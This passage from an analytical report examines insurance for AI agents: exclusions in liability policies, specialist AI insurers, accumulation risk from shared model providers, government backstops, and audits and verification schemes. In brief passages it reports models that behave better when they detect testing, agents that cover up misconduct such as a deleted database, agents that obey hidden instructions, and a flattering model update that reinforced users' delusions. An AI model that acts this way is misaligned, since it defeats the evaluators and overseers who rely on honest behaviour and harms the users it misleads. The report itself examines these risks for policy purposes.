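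Trout replies that outsiders can test a live AI system cheaply. He and his co-authors argue that tests can distinguish between two systems built on the same model, which a price based on the customer's size and sector cannot do. He also thinks Schwarcz and Wolff are too gloomy about cyber insurers, which have become better at checking their customers.

Cheap tests would largely answer the commercial objection. In the opening example, careful companies had an expected loss of $5,000 but paid a price based on the $10,000 average. Proving that it was careful would save such a company up to $5,000 a year, so a $2,000 test would be worth taking but a $15,000 inspection would not. As more careful companies took the test, those left untested would be mostly careless, and their price would rise until a careful company could save close to $10,000 by being tested.

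Frequent testing could undo this advantage. Trout and colleagues note that some AI standards already require technical tests every quarter because systems and attacks change quickly. Four tests at $2,000 each would cost $8,000 a year, which is more than the first careful companies would save. Automation may lower the cost, but someone also has to give the testers access, set up realistic cases and review the failures.

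Trout and colleagues also expect insurers to find it easier to share data about AI than about cyber incidents. Data on how often an agent invents facts, for example, don't help hackers or reveal personal details. The data also go out of date within months, so an insurer gives up less by sharing them. Both points seem right for accidents. But a record of how often an agent obeys hidden instructions could be useful to attackers, and a record of its false promises would be useful to a lawyer suing the company. Fear of lawsuits was one reason cyber insurers had such poor records. Trout and colleagues still expect insurers to keep their data private by default, unless reinsurers, industry bodies or governments push them to share.

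Schwarcz and Wolff are probably right about most of the market for the next few years. Few insurers have the staff to test AI systems, and they face the same pressure to keep applications short as cyber insurers did. But the argument is stronger on why insurers might not test than on whether testing would fail. It also seems less persuasive for deployers than for the companies that build large models, because a travel company's AI agent has a narrow job and testers can tell when it gets the refund rules wrong.

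### Cover that nobody chose for its AI

Stand-alone policies now cover most cyber risk, while AI risk is spread across many types of policy. Schwarcz and Wolff expect this spread to slow insurers' learning, because no single team will see all the claims. The spread also affects adverse selection and moral hazard in opposite directions.

Suppose companies each pay $50,000 a year for liability insurance that does not mention AI. Using AI adds $1,000 a year to a careful company's expected claims and $5,000 to a careless one's, and half the companies are careful. If the insurer eventually raises everyone's premium by the average, $3,000, a careful company overpays by $2,000. It is unlikely to give up its liability insurance over 4 per cent of its old premium. If the insurer instead excludes AI and sells that cover separately for $3,000, a careful company will buy it only if it is willing to pay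 three times its expected loss.

There is little adverse selection over AI while policies neither mention nor exclude it, because companies buy them for other reasons. Moral hazard is less constrained, because the insurer asks nothing about AI. A company can stop checking its AI agent's answers without paying a higher premium or breaking a condition of its policy. The reassuring studies of cyber insurance are weak evidence here, because those policies often came with security requirements.

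Most cover for AI agents is still silent, but that may not last. Trout and colleagues report that Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to create "repurchase demand", as companies try to buy back the cover they lost. Those companies will be choosing AI cover specifically, many for the first time, and insurers will have to work out whether the keenest buyers are the most cautious or are hiding the most risk.

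## Why are insurers excluding AI or offering only small limits?

Insurers spent much of 2026 getting permission to exclude AI risks from existing policies, while a few specialists began selling AI cover separately, with small limits.

### What the new exclusions remove

Many US insurers use standard wording from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In 2025 ISO filed three optional exclusions for generative AI with state regulators, to take effect on January 1, 2026. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) describes them alongside new exclusions for assault and human trafficking, so AI was one of several risks that insurers might want to drop.

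All three AI exclusions apply to general liability insurance. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) gives Verisk's summary of them. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from the cover that companies buy for their products and completed work.

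Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, excludes personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. The forms define generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues criticise this definition for not distinguishing chatbots from agents that act on their own.

If the travel company's agent gives bad safety advice and a traveller falls ill, CG 40 47 removes the cover but CG 40 48 does not. If the agent falsely accuses a hotel of fraud, both forms remove it. False refund promises cause purely financial loss, which does not appear in any of the forms, so the company would look to its professional liability policy.

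The insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for professional liability, and for the policies that protect directors and managers of benefit plans. Policyholder Pulse, a law blog, lists what it bars:

- claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI
- claims over what a company said about AI
- alleged violations of AI laws
- demands to investigate or monitor AI risks

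Berkley's definition of AI begins with "any machine-based system" and could plausibly include a spam filter. CSIS objects most to the word "alleged", because the defendant could lose its cover if a claimant's lawyer mentions AI in a complaint, even when AI had nothing to do with the harm. A court might not read the clause so literally, but the company would have to pay to argue the point. Haynes Boone, a law firm that advises policyholders, quotes a similar clause from another policy and points out that customers can negotiate such terms.

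### How many insurers use them?

In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from business policies. CSIS, which cites the report, adds that more than 60 insurance groups have filed for exclusions, mostly using ISO's forms.

These figures measure permission to exclude AI, and an insurer with permission might not use it. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusion, according to AI Central's newsletter article *The coverage gap*. In May, The Legal Intelligencer's *The Continued Rise of Generative AI Exclusions in Commercial Insurance Policies* (2026) noted that some insurers had not adopted the exclusions, but that they were expected to become more standard. By mid-November, Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*, reported that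 they were spreading through general and professional liability policies. Nobody seems to know how many policies contain one, because each state regulator sees only its own filings and no institution has combined them, according to CSIS.

An estimate from March put over 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents in silent cover. The share is probably lower now, because business policies usually last a year and most have come up for renewal since the ISO forms took effect. It could fall further if ISO issues exclusions aimed at agents. Verisk confirmed in July that it was working on them, though CSIS says in one place that Verisk was drafting them and in another that it was only considering them. The definition in the existing forms may already include most agents, since they run on models that create content.

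CSIS also reproduces a table, adapted from work by the broker Aon, that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of business insurance. The table lists 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. This is weak evidence that insurers are retreating from AI, because many of those policies would not cover such a loss even if AI were not involved. For example, few companies expect their employment liability insurance to cover a patent dispute.

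### Who sells AI cover?

The table below combines details from CSIS, AI Central, and Leung and colleagues. "None reported" means none of the three mentions a figure or requirement. Leung and colleagues warn that insurers may promise more in their public descriptions than in their contracts.

| Seller | What the policy pays for | Highest limit | Audit or test of the customer's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
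| Munich Re (aiSure) | A model performs worse than an agreed target | None reported | Munich Re evaluated at least one insured tool itself |
| Armilla | Invented facts, poor performance, breaches of regulation | $25 million | Armilla examines the system |
| AIUC | An agent invents facts, leaks data or infringes intellectual property | $50 million | Independent audit, with tests every quarter |
| Testudo | Lawsuits over a company's use of generative AI | None reported | None reported |
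| CFC | AI losses within seven existing products | None reported | None reported |
| HSB | Injury, property damage and advertising claims at small businesses | None reported | None reported |
| AXA XL | Poisoned training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU's AI Act | None reported | None reported |

AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company), Trout's employer, is the only seller here that clearly requires an independent audit as a condition of cover. AXA XL offers its cover only to companies that develop or deploy their own generative models. The travel company rents its model, so it would not qualify.

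Some of the others almost certainly insure unaudited deployments. HSB, part of Munich Re, launched its product in March 2026 for small and medium-sized businesses. One of its examples is water damage caused by a chatbot's faulty installation instructions for an appliance. A small shop is unlikely to pay for an audit before buying cover for that kind of risk. Coalition has included AI cover in its basic cyber policy since 2025, and it is unlikely to have audited the AI of 100,000 customers.

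Silent cover includes unaudited deployments too. The law firm Jones Day (2026) lists several older policies that might pay. For example, if an AI failure at a logistics platform disrupted a company's supplies, the company's cyber or property insurance might cover its lost income. Whether insurers can cover unaudited AI profitably is unknown, because none of the specialist products has a published claims record. Armilla and AIUC had each been selling liability cover for less than two years when Leung and colleagues wrote in mid-2026.

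### Three reasons for caution

CSIS regards hidden information as the most basic reason for insurers' retreat from AI cover. Fathom, the non-profit that sponsored its paper, had a stake in that diagnosis because it developed a proposal for licensed organisations to verify AI systems. Insurers could also be cautious because data are scarce, or because one cause could produce losses for many customers. The three explanations lead to different predictions.

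If hidden information is the main problem, customers who let insurers inspect their systems should get much more cover, and insurers should have little reason to exclude losses that the customer can neither foresee nor prevent. In Rothschild and Stiglitz's model, even customers who reveal nothing can buy full cover if they pay the highest rate.

Scarce data should lead insurers to charge high prices and offer low limits to nearly everyone, and these terms would ease as claims came in. One large customer with an unfamiliar risk would have as much trouble buying cover as a thousand small customers.

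If accumulation risk is the problem, insurers should be fairly relaxed about a large loss at one company but strict about anything that could cause losses at many companies at once. They would stay strict even with customers whose safeguards they had inspected.

### A thousand deployers and one shared model

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together hold over 80 per cent of the market for business access to large models, according to Trout and colleagues. A fault at one of them could quickly reach thousands of deployers. In 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that made it more flattering, and withdrew it a week later after people found that it reinforced users' delusions. Deployers can also share risks that don't come from the model. Researchers found a flaw that could leak customer data from every agent built with Salesforce's Agentforce, and a single court ruling could make deployers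 liable for something they had all assumed was safe.

To see how this affects the price of insurance, suppose 1,000 deployers each buy a $10 million limit and have a 2 per cent yearly chance of losing all of it. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects 20 claims a year, or $200 million. In a bad year that comes once in 200 years, it would pay about 32 claims, or $320 million.

If there is also a 1 per cent chance each year that a shared model fails and causes a $10 million loss at 400 of the deployers, expected claims rise by only about $40 million. But because this failure is more likely than 1 in 200, the 1-in-200 year now includes it. About 12 of the other 600 deployers would have an ordinary loss in the same year, for a total of about 412 claims and $4.12 billion.

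Suppose the insurer holds enough capital to survive that year, and investors want 10 per cent a year for tying up their money, as in the opening example.

| | Independent losses only | With the shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $200 million | $239 million |
| 1-in-200 year | $320 million | $4.12 billion |
| Capital needed beyond expected claims | $120 million | $3.88 billion |
| Yearly cost of that capital | $12 million | $388 million |
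| Premium per deployer, before expenses and profit | $212,000 | $627,000 |

Expected claims rise by a fifth, but the premium almost triples. Deployers that would pay at most twice their expected loss now refuse to buy. Accumulation can therefore leave a market without buyers even when the insurer knows everything about their risk.

Better safeguards at the deployers would do little to lower the premium. Halving the rate of ordinary losses from 2 to 1 per cent would cut it by nearly half if losses were independent, from $212,000 to $109,000, but by only 15 per cent with the shared failure, to $532,000. Spreading the deployers across different models would lower the premium much more. If the 400 used four models that failed independently, with 100 deployers on each, the 1-in-200 year would cost about $1.23 billion and the premium would be about $340,000.

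The result also depends heavily on the chance of a shared failure, which nobody knows. If that chance were 0.4 per cent instead of 1 per cent, a shared failure would no longer determine the losses in a 1-in-200 year. The insurer would need capital for a year with losses of about $350 million, and the premium would drop to about $229,000. But a shared failure would still cost more than $4 billion and probably bankrupt the insurer. No test or claims record could reliably distinguish between the two probabilities.

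The example is harsh in assuming that every affected deployer loses its whole limit. If a shared failure cost each of the 400 only $1 million, it would add about $400 million to that year's claims. Trout and colleagues mention two things that might reduce the losses from a real failure: providers run several families of models that fail in different ways, and most companies that build AI applications keep a backup from another provider. A backup works well when a model goes offline but is less useful when the model keeps running and gives wrong answers that nobody notices.

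### Which explanation fits?

The most direct evidence for accumulation comes from Kevin Kalinich of Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but could not afford a mistake by an AI provider that caused 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Kalinich arranges insurance and does not put up the capital, so this is an informed opinion about other companies' limits.

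The exclusions insurers choose also point towards accumulation. Trout and colleagues report that insurers now manage shared failures with low limits and exclusions, such as those for large outages at model providers. Moral hazard doesn't explain an outage exclusion well, because the travel company can't make its provider more careful. Nor does adverse selection, because the company has no inside knowledge of when the provider will fail.

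OpenAI's own insurance is harder to explain by accumulation. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. This is six times AIUC's highest limit, which fits Kalinich's claim that insurers can cope with one big loss. But OpenAI faces lawsuits for billions of dollars, and CSIS notes that a large company can buy several billion dollars of property insurance. If accumulation across customers were the only obstacle, insurers could have sold OpenAI much more cover.

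The more likely reason is that nobody can say how large the claims might be. Courts have barely begun to decide what model providers owe, and inspecting OpenAI's systems would not settle that. Hidden information could also be part of the reason, since OpenAI knows far more about its models than any insurer does, but so much cover is at stake that months of inspection would be worthwhile for both sides. Accumulation may contribute too, because a serious fault at OpenAI could also lead to claims from many of the same insurers' other customers.

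Insurers seem willing to cover a risk without much history if they can measure it in advance, so scarce data isn't a complete explanation either. Leung and colleagues describe a companion study that compared AI cover with 3,054 public incidents. Seven products covered model drift, the gradual decline in a model's accuracy as the world changes, but the study found no incidents of it. Three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent type of recent incident. Drift rarely makes the news, so the absence of public incidents doesn't mean it is harmless.

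Other facts fit more than one explanation. CSIS thinks AXA XL excludes companies that rent their models because an underwriter can check a system more easily when the customer controls it. But companies that rent also tend to share a provider, so accumulation would justify the same restriction. AIUC requires an audit and offers twice Armilla's limit, as the hidden-information explanation would predict. But with only two sellers to compare, the difference could easily come from how much capital backs each one.

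Insurers may also be excluding AI simply because they have never charged for the risk. The reinsurance broker Lockton Re wrote in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks". An insurer in that position might reasonably exclude the risk before working out what to charge for it.

Accumulation seems the best explanation for excluding failures at model providers. It probably also adds to insurers' worries about silent cover, because so many businesses hold general liability insurance. Scarce data better explains the low limits on new products and on OpenAI's cover. Hidden information explains why some sellers insist on tests, but there is little sign that it is the main reason insurers are excluding AI or limiting cover. This judgement is based on public statements and products, and insurers' own capital models might support a different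 one.

Trout and colleagues believe that accumulation risk from AI is currently low or manageable, and that no shared failure has yet caused a major insured loss. If they are right, insurers are reacting to a danger they expect to grow. Cyber insurers have also faced shared failures. The NotPetya malware hit many companies, and in 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disabled computers at many companies at once. These events cast doubt on CSIS's argument that cyber insurers had an easier time because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others with the same software. Cyber insurance grew despite such events, partly because insurers passed about half their premiums on to reinsurers.

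### How insurers can limit a shared failure

Insurers could exclude failures of the provider's model, which would bring the premium in the worked example back to $212,000. But the deployer would then bear a loss that it can do little to prevent, and most providers' standard terms would let it recover no more than a year's fees. The exclusion is also hard to apply because insurers often cannot tell whether the model or the deployer caused a loss. Trout and colleagues warn that, without detailed logs, the exclusion only moves the uncertainty from writing the contract to settling the claim.

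An insurer can limit its AI losses with a sub-limit, which caps what a policy pays for one type of loss. If it cut its AI cover from $10 million to $1 million per deployer, its loss in a 1-in-200 year would fall from $4.12 billion to $412 million. This protects the insurer, but the price of each dollar of cover would stay the same. A company may also think its AI losses are covered and discover the cap only when it claims.

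A related problem is how to count losses. Suppose the agent makes 2,000 false refund promises of $400 each, and the policy has a $50,000 deductible and a $250,000 limit. The insurer pays $250,000 if the promises count as one loss of $800,000, but nothing if they count as separate losses, because each is below the deductible. After the attacks on the World Trade Center, billions of dollars depended on whether the two planes counted as one event or two. Trout and colleagues suggest that AI policies should specify in advance what makes errors related, such as a single faulty dataset.

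*Insurers can share the risk with other investors.* A reinsurer can use the same capital to back AI cover and earthquake cover, because an AI disaster and a major earthquake are unlikely to happen in the same year. It can therefore charge less than the insurer in the example, which has only AI customers. Sharing the risk works less well if an AI disaster also causes a stock market crash. AI companies have accounted for about three-quarters of the returns on the S&P 500 since ChatGPT's release, so reinsurers could lose part of their investments when the claims arrive.

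Catastrophe bonds draw on a larger group of investors, who lose their money if a specified disaster happens. They are expensive and supply only about 0.5 per cent of the cover in the cyber market. Leung and colleagues also point out that there is no agreed trigger for AI bonds. A bond that paid after a long outage at a provider would not help deployers whose model stayed online but gave bad advice.

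Customers could insure one another through a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. Leung and colleagues think this could work for deployers in the same sector, with reinsurance for the largest losses. A group of hospitals could set its own safety standards and share the cost of ordinary mistakes. But if they all used the same model and it failed, they would all need to claim at once, and the mutual would have the same problem as any other insurer. Keeping a second AI provider ready would help more, and the hospitals could do that without insurance.

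### Should governments cover the worst losses?

Governments have stepped in before when insurers would not cover a disaster on their own. Britain set up Pool Re in 1993 after IRA bombs in London led reinsurers to stop covering terrorism. After the September 11 attacks, insurers withdrew cover, which delayed construction projects and helped to ground airlines, and the United States passed its Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in 2002. For nuclear accidents, the Price-Anderson Act now provides a first layer of about $500 million from private insurers and a second of about $13 billion from the nuclear industry, with the government as a backstop.

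CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar arrangement for AI, in which private money would be used first. In the worked example, if the government paid for everything above $500 million in total claims, the insurer would need far less capital and the premium would fall from $627,000 to about $233,000. The government would expect to pay about $36 million a year, so it could charge each deployer $36,000, and each would still pay far less than the original premium.

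The arrangement saves money because taxpayers take on a 1 per cent chance of a $3.6 billion bill and are paid only the average cost of that risk. It could also make that bill more likely. A deployer would pay the same flat charge whether it used the most popular model or an unusual one, so the price would not discourage deployers from all depending on the same provider. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the terrorism programme, which they call a straight subsidy, has encouraged moral hazard. They prefer the nuclear arrangement because the industry has to pay before the government does.

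CSIS acknowledges a weakness in the nuclear comparison. The United States has only about a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, whereas companies have built AI models into millions of business processes. Somebody would have to decide whether thousands of scattered losses came from the same failure. Merck's dispute with its insurers over NotPetya lasted until 2024, even though it involved a single company and a well-known attack. CSIS therefore wants the law to define in advance what counts as a catastrophic model failure, how large the losses must be and who certifies it. Such a law would be difficult to write because this type of disaster has not happened yet.

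Abraham and Sharkey would probably call a government backstop premature, because they expect private insurers to solve the problem as they did with cyber risk. CSIS replies that if they are right, a backstop would cost nothing, because the government would never have to pay. That isn't quite true, because a promise to cover the worst losses can change companies' behaviour as soon as they believe it, even if no disaster follows. But governments may already be making that promise unintentionally. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly refuse to help after a large enough disaster, and that an explicit backstop would at least let it demand premiums and safety measures beforehand.

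## Can audits and monitoring make cover workable, and who would require them?

Audits and monitoring might help insurers tell careful deployers from careless ones, if they examine the system a deployer actually runs and cost less than the cover is worth to the deployer. A public backstop could pay for losses too large for private insurers, but it would not help them make that distinction.

### What a certificate reveals

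In the simplest kind of audit, an outside firm checks whether a company meets a published standard and issues a certificate if it does. ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization, sets out how an organisation should manage AI of any kind. AIUC-1, which AIUC launched in 2025, is specifically about AI agents. Most of the comparison below comes from Trout and colleagues, three of whom work for AIUC.

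| | ISO 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Main subject | The organisation's system for managing AI | The agent, and the safeguards and policies around it |
| Invented facts | Not mentioned, though the company must define and document its own checks | Specific safeguards, such as filters that compare answers with source documents |
| Minimum test scores | None | Yes, in tests every quarter |
| Revision of the standard | Probably every five years | Every quarter |
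| Who approves the auditors | Outside accreditation bodies | AIUC |

An ISO 42001 certificate would show an insurer that somebody at the travel company was responsible for AI risk and kept records of testing, but not how often the agent promises refunds by mistake. AIUC-1 comes closer to testing that. Sensiba, a firm with provisional accreditation to audit against AIUC-1, says that auditors review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent must face thousands of hostile prompts before AIUC issues a certificate. Sensiba sells these audits, so its description is better evidence of what an audit should include than of how thorough it is.

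The certificate may also cover the wrong system. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security executive Lenny Zeltser points out that the standard does not define an AI agent, so the company seeking the certificate decides which agent, tools and data to include. He describes the standard as a framework for companies that sell agents. If the travel company bought its agent from a certified seller, its own deployment would still be unaudited, and the auditors might never have seen the refund limits the travel company set.

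### Tests and data after the sale

Trout and colleagues want insurers to combine yearly audits with quarterly tests. Auditors would report problems, give the company time to fix them, and then check again. A company that didn't fix them would pay more or lose its cover. Besides testing ordinary performance and trying to break the agent, testers could deliberately introduce a fault. In a system with several agents, for instance, they might corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others catch the error or pass it on.

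All this takes a lot of labour, so Trout and colleagues expect insurers to eventually turn to model providers for information that takes less work to gather. A provider can see which version of its model a customer uses, whether the content filter is on, how often it blocks requests and which tools the agent calls. With the customer's permission, it could pass some of this to the insurer. The insurer might then notice that the travel company's agent had started issuing refunds itself, or had moved from hotel bookings to medical advice. It could also charge by usage, as some vehicle insurers do with driving data.

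This would help with moral hazard, because the information keeps arriving after the company has bought its policy. It would still leave gaps, since the provider may be able to see that the agent asked an employee to approve a refund, but not whether the employee read the request. The company's own logs would be better evidence because they would show how quickly employees approve refunds, and somebody who approves 300 an hour is probably not reading the requests.

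Some sellers want to control the agent as well as monitor it. Hinton reports that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, plans to monitor every agent a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and cover the remaining risk with its own money, which gives it a good reason to monitor carefully. But Harbor has just raised $10 million, the size of a single loss in the three-group example, so it would probably need backing from other insurers to offer large limits.

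### Pricing from an agent's log

The most detailed proposal is in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, by Binyan Xu and colleagues. They would price each job an agent does for a particular customer, using a log of the agent's actions, called a trace. Fixed rules score every action on five features: how hard it is to undo, how much it could affect, how uncertain it is, when it comes in the job, and how clearly a loss could be attributed to it. The first feature multiplies all the others, so an action that only reads data scores zero.

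The rules then combine the trace with facts about the customer and the policy:

expected claim = p × v × (1 − ρ) × E[min(max(S − D, 0), C)]

Here p is the chance of a claim, v is a discount for doubt about whether the agent caused the loss, and ρ is the percentage share that the customer bears. S is the size of the loss, D the deductible and C the limit. E means an average over possible loss sizes. Suppose a job has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $300,000 loss, v is 0.8, the limit is $1 million, and the customer bears 10 per cent of the loss above a $50,000 deductible. The expected claim is then 0.02 × 0.8 × 0.9 × $250,000, or $3,600.

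Xu and colleagues simulated 25,000 jobs for four types of customer. An insurer that knew only which AI product a customer used, and charged all its users the same price, mispriced jobs by $17,700 on average. An insurer that also knew the customer, the task and the trace was off by $569. At the single price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per job, while financial companies underpaid by up to $55,000. The low-risk customers then left and the price rose, as in Akerlof's market.

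The fall from $17,700 to $569 was measured on synthetic losses, which makes it much less impressive. Xu and colleagues calculated the "true" expected loss with their own formula, and the accurate price used the same information as that formula. The simulation therefore measures how much an insurer loses by ignoring part of the formula, not whether the formula predicts real claims. An expert review left 295 of 300 labels unchanged, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this does not establish that the dollar amounts are right. The price also depends on what the agent did during the job, whereas an insurer has to set a yearly premium in advance.

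They also used 1,000 real traces from coding agents, though the losses still came from their rules. Using the trace to decide which jobs needed extra checks cut the average loss in the worst 5 per cent of jobs by 72 per cent. The method intervened in 18.8 per cent of jobs, while a panel of AI reviewers had to intervene in 51.3 per cent for the same result. The score was only modestly informative. On 5,000 real coding runs, it ranked a riskier run above a safer one about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

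More accurate prices did not make the simulated insurer safe either. It also had to charge extra for rare, large losses, which drove some customers away.

The condition that Xu and colleagues put on their method may be more useful to insurers. The method works only for an agent with a defined job and limited permissions, because otherwise the agent's past jobs are a poor guide to its next one. The travel company's agent could meet this condition, but a general assistant that employees use for anything they like could not.

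### How much can an audit cost?

The three groups of deployers had yearly chances of 1, 3 and 8 per cent of losing $10 million. Only the riskiest group bought cover when the insurer could not tell the groups apart and deployers would pay at most 1.3 times their expected loss. Now suppose an auditor can identify each deployer's group without error, and the deployer pays the fee.

| Group | Most it will pay | Fair premium plus a $20,000 audit | Fair premium plus a $50,000 audit |
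|---|---|---|---|
| Safest | $130,000 | $120,000, buys | $150,000, refuses |
| Middle | $390,000 | $320,000, buys | $350,000, buys |
| Riskiest | $1,040,000 | $820,000, buys | $850,000, buys |

With the $20,000 audit, all three groups can buy cover. The riskiest group can skip the audit and pay $800,000, because the insurer will assume that anyone who refuses an audit is in that group. The $50,000 audit is too expensive for the safest deployers, who will pay only $30,000 more than their expected loss. The middle group can still buy cover, so there are twice as many buyers as there would be without audits.

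Audits are much harder to justify for small companies. If the possible loss were $500,000 and the chances of a loss stayed the same, the safest group would expect to lose $5,000 a year and could spend at most $1,500 on an audit. The riskiest group could spend at most $12,000. An insurer that required a $20,000 audit would therefore have no customers, but without that requirement, it could sell cover to the riskiest group.

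Fourteen small companies that ran the same agent in the same way could split a $20,000 audit for about $1,430 each. But if one of them raised its agent's refund limit or switched off a filter, the audit would no longer apply to that company's system. Data supplied automatically by the model provider seem more promising for small companies, because checking one more customer could cost very little.

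Real audits are also sometimes wrong. Suppose the $20,000 audit passes every deployer in the safest group and none in the middle group, but wrongly passes 5 per cent of the riskiest. Passing would save a risky deployer about $667,000 in premium, so a 5 per cent chance of passing is worth about $33,000 to it, which is more than the fee. If all the riskiest deployers take the audit, the safe and risky deployers that pass will together have an average expected loss of about $133,000. This is more than the safest group will pay for cover, even if the audit is free.

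If the audit wrongly passed only 2 per cent of risky applicants, an attempt would be worth about $14,000 to a risky deployer. That is less than the $20,000 fee, so it would not apply. The fee therefore helps to keep out risky applicants, as long as the audit is accurate enough. But an audit that wrongly fails safe deployers can deter them too. Passing is worth $30,000 to a safe deployer, which pays the fee whether or not it passes, so it will apply only if it has at least a two-thirds chance of passing.

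### Passing the audit without being safe

A correct audit result can go out of date. The travel company might pass in January, receive a new model from its provider in March and let the agent issue larger refunds in June. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. Adding four tests a year at $5,000 each would help, but it would raise the yearly cost of auditing from $20,000 to $40,000, and the safest group would leave again.

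Companies also prepare for audits. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, AIUC helps applicants find and fix weaknesses as part of a process that usually takes four to eight weeks. The fixes are useful if they last, but a company could tighten its filters for the test and loosen them when customers complain. Insurers could make this harder with unannounced tests, or by checking whether the agent's live logs resemble the test results. Zeltser adds that documents alone can satisfy AIUC-1 for some of the controls that depend on judgement.

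Auditors may have reasons to be lenient. A company seeking AIUC-1 certification chooses its own auditor, and auditing firms want repeat business. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated and gave inflated ratings. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a good answer if AIUC keeps a large part of those losses, but it is weaker if AIUC passes most of them to other insurers. A certifier with no insurance business would have even less to lose from a bad certificate.

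A newer problem is that some models detect when somebody is testing them, and their output sometimes mentions the test. If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, the insurer will underestimate the risk.

This probably matters little for ordinary errors, since a model that misapplies a refund rule is likely to misapply it in a test too. It matters more for rare, deliberate misconduct, such as covering up a deleted database. Auditors could replay real customer conversations to make tests look more like normal work, but they would still need to stop the agent from paying real refunds.

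### Assessors at the model providers

Outside assessors already examine some of the models that deployers rent. METR, a non-profit evaluator, has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI for dangerous abilities.

Such a test examines the model, not how the travel company uses it. An assessor at Anthropic might find that a model obeys hidden instructions too readily, which would be useful to an insurer worried that thousands of its customers use the same model. But the assessor would have no reason to know that the travel company allows refunds of up to $500 without approval, or that its night staff approve everything the agent suggests. Companies that build models need to be audited for faults that affect all their customers, but an insurer needs something else to tell which of those customers are riskier.

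The same applies to new audit laws in Illinois and New York. CSIS notes that both states require outside audits of companies that develop frontier models, but neither licenses the auditors or attaches legal consequences to the results. It also describes a federal draft from June 2026 that proposed licensed auditors, but only for the largest developers.

### Who would insist on an audit?

An insurer that requires audits has to compete with insurers that don't. In theory, the insurers that don't should lose money. Suppose one insurer requires the $20,000 audit and another sells unaudited cover for $350,000. The two safer groups choose the first insurer because their total cost is lower, even with the audit. The riskiest deployers choose the second, which collects $350,000 from each of them, though each costs it $800,000.

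The mistake can take a while to show. In about one year in five, the lax insurer with 20 of these customers would collect $7 million in premiums and have no claims. It might conclude that audits were unnecessary and cut its price below $120,000, and then even safe deployers would stop paying for audits. Cyber insurers that asked more questions than their rivals also lost business.

Reinsurers are in a better position than insurers to require audits, because each can back many competing insurers. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to require minimum safeguards from the insurers they back, and describe lax underwriting as something reinsurers choose to allow. But reinsurers also compete with one another. They probably most fear a fault at a shared model provider, which audits of deployers would do little to prevent.

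Customers can also require audits. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason for a company to seek AIUC-1 certification is that buyers ask for it. A bank buying a customer-service agent can refuse to sign until the seller produces a certificate. But few people booking holidays with the travel company will ask who tested its chatbot. Customer pressure should therefore work better on companies that sell agents to other businesses than on many of the deployers that use them.

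Insurers could try to agree on a common standard. In 1894 American property insurers helped found Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment for fire hazards. Insurers came to rely on its mark when deciding whether to cover a product, and lawmakers later built its standards into electrical codes. Trout and colleagues see this as a model for AI, though they warn that competition law makes it difficult for insurers to agree on minimum requirements. AI agents are also harder to certify because they can change after a test without the deployer touching them, whereas a product such as a toaster usually stays the same.

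### Licensed verifiers

CSIS proposes that governments license auditors called independent verification organisations, an idea developed by its sponsor, Fathom. A state would decide which harms to prevent, and a licensed organisation would work out how to test for them and verify individual AI systems. Companies would take part because verification would give them some protection in court.

In June 2026, Connecticut passed a law that allows up to five of these organisations to operate in a pilot from July 2027. Participation is voluntary, and courts will give verification a defined weight as evidence. Unlike the Illinois and New York laws, the pilot can cover a specific deployment, so the travel company could in principle use it.

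An Ohio bill, still in committee in August, would go further by having courts presume that a verified company was not liable for the kind of harm the verifier had checked for. A claimant could overcome that presumption only with strong evidence of intentional misconduct, false statements to the verifier, or risks the company discovered later and concealed.

That seems too generous to deployers. Suppose the travel company passes in January and then gradually stops checking the agent's answers. The company might keep its legal protection unless this counted as concealing a risk. The presumption would then act like free liability insurance with no later inspection, and injured customers would bear the losses. Connecticut's weaker benefit has less of this problem, but it gives companies less reason to take part.

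The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that companies will choose and pay their own verifiers, and will look for lenient ones. CSIS replies that the state can supervise verifiers, that both state bills ban verifiers' staff from holding shares in the companies they verify, and that an insurer relying on the result still has money at stake. These safeguards improve on those for credit-rating agencies, but five licensed verifiers could still compete for the same clients, and a ban on owning shares doesn't stop verifiers from depending on their clients for fees. It would be safer for the insurer or the state to choose the verifier.

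To improve information across the market, CSIS also proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, run a confidential database of AI incidents. Companies that reported voluntarily would get some legal protection. CSIS based the idea on an aviation system to which pilots and air traffic controllers send tens of thousands of reports a year. Reporting of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure would be compulsory. This would help with the scarcity of information, but like existing databases, it would not count deployers that had no incidents.

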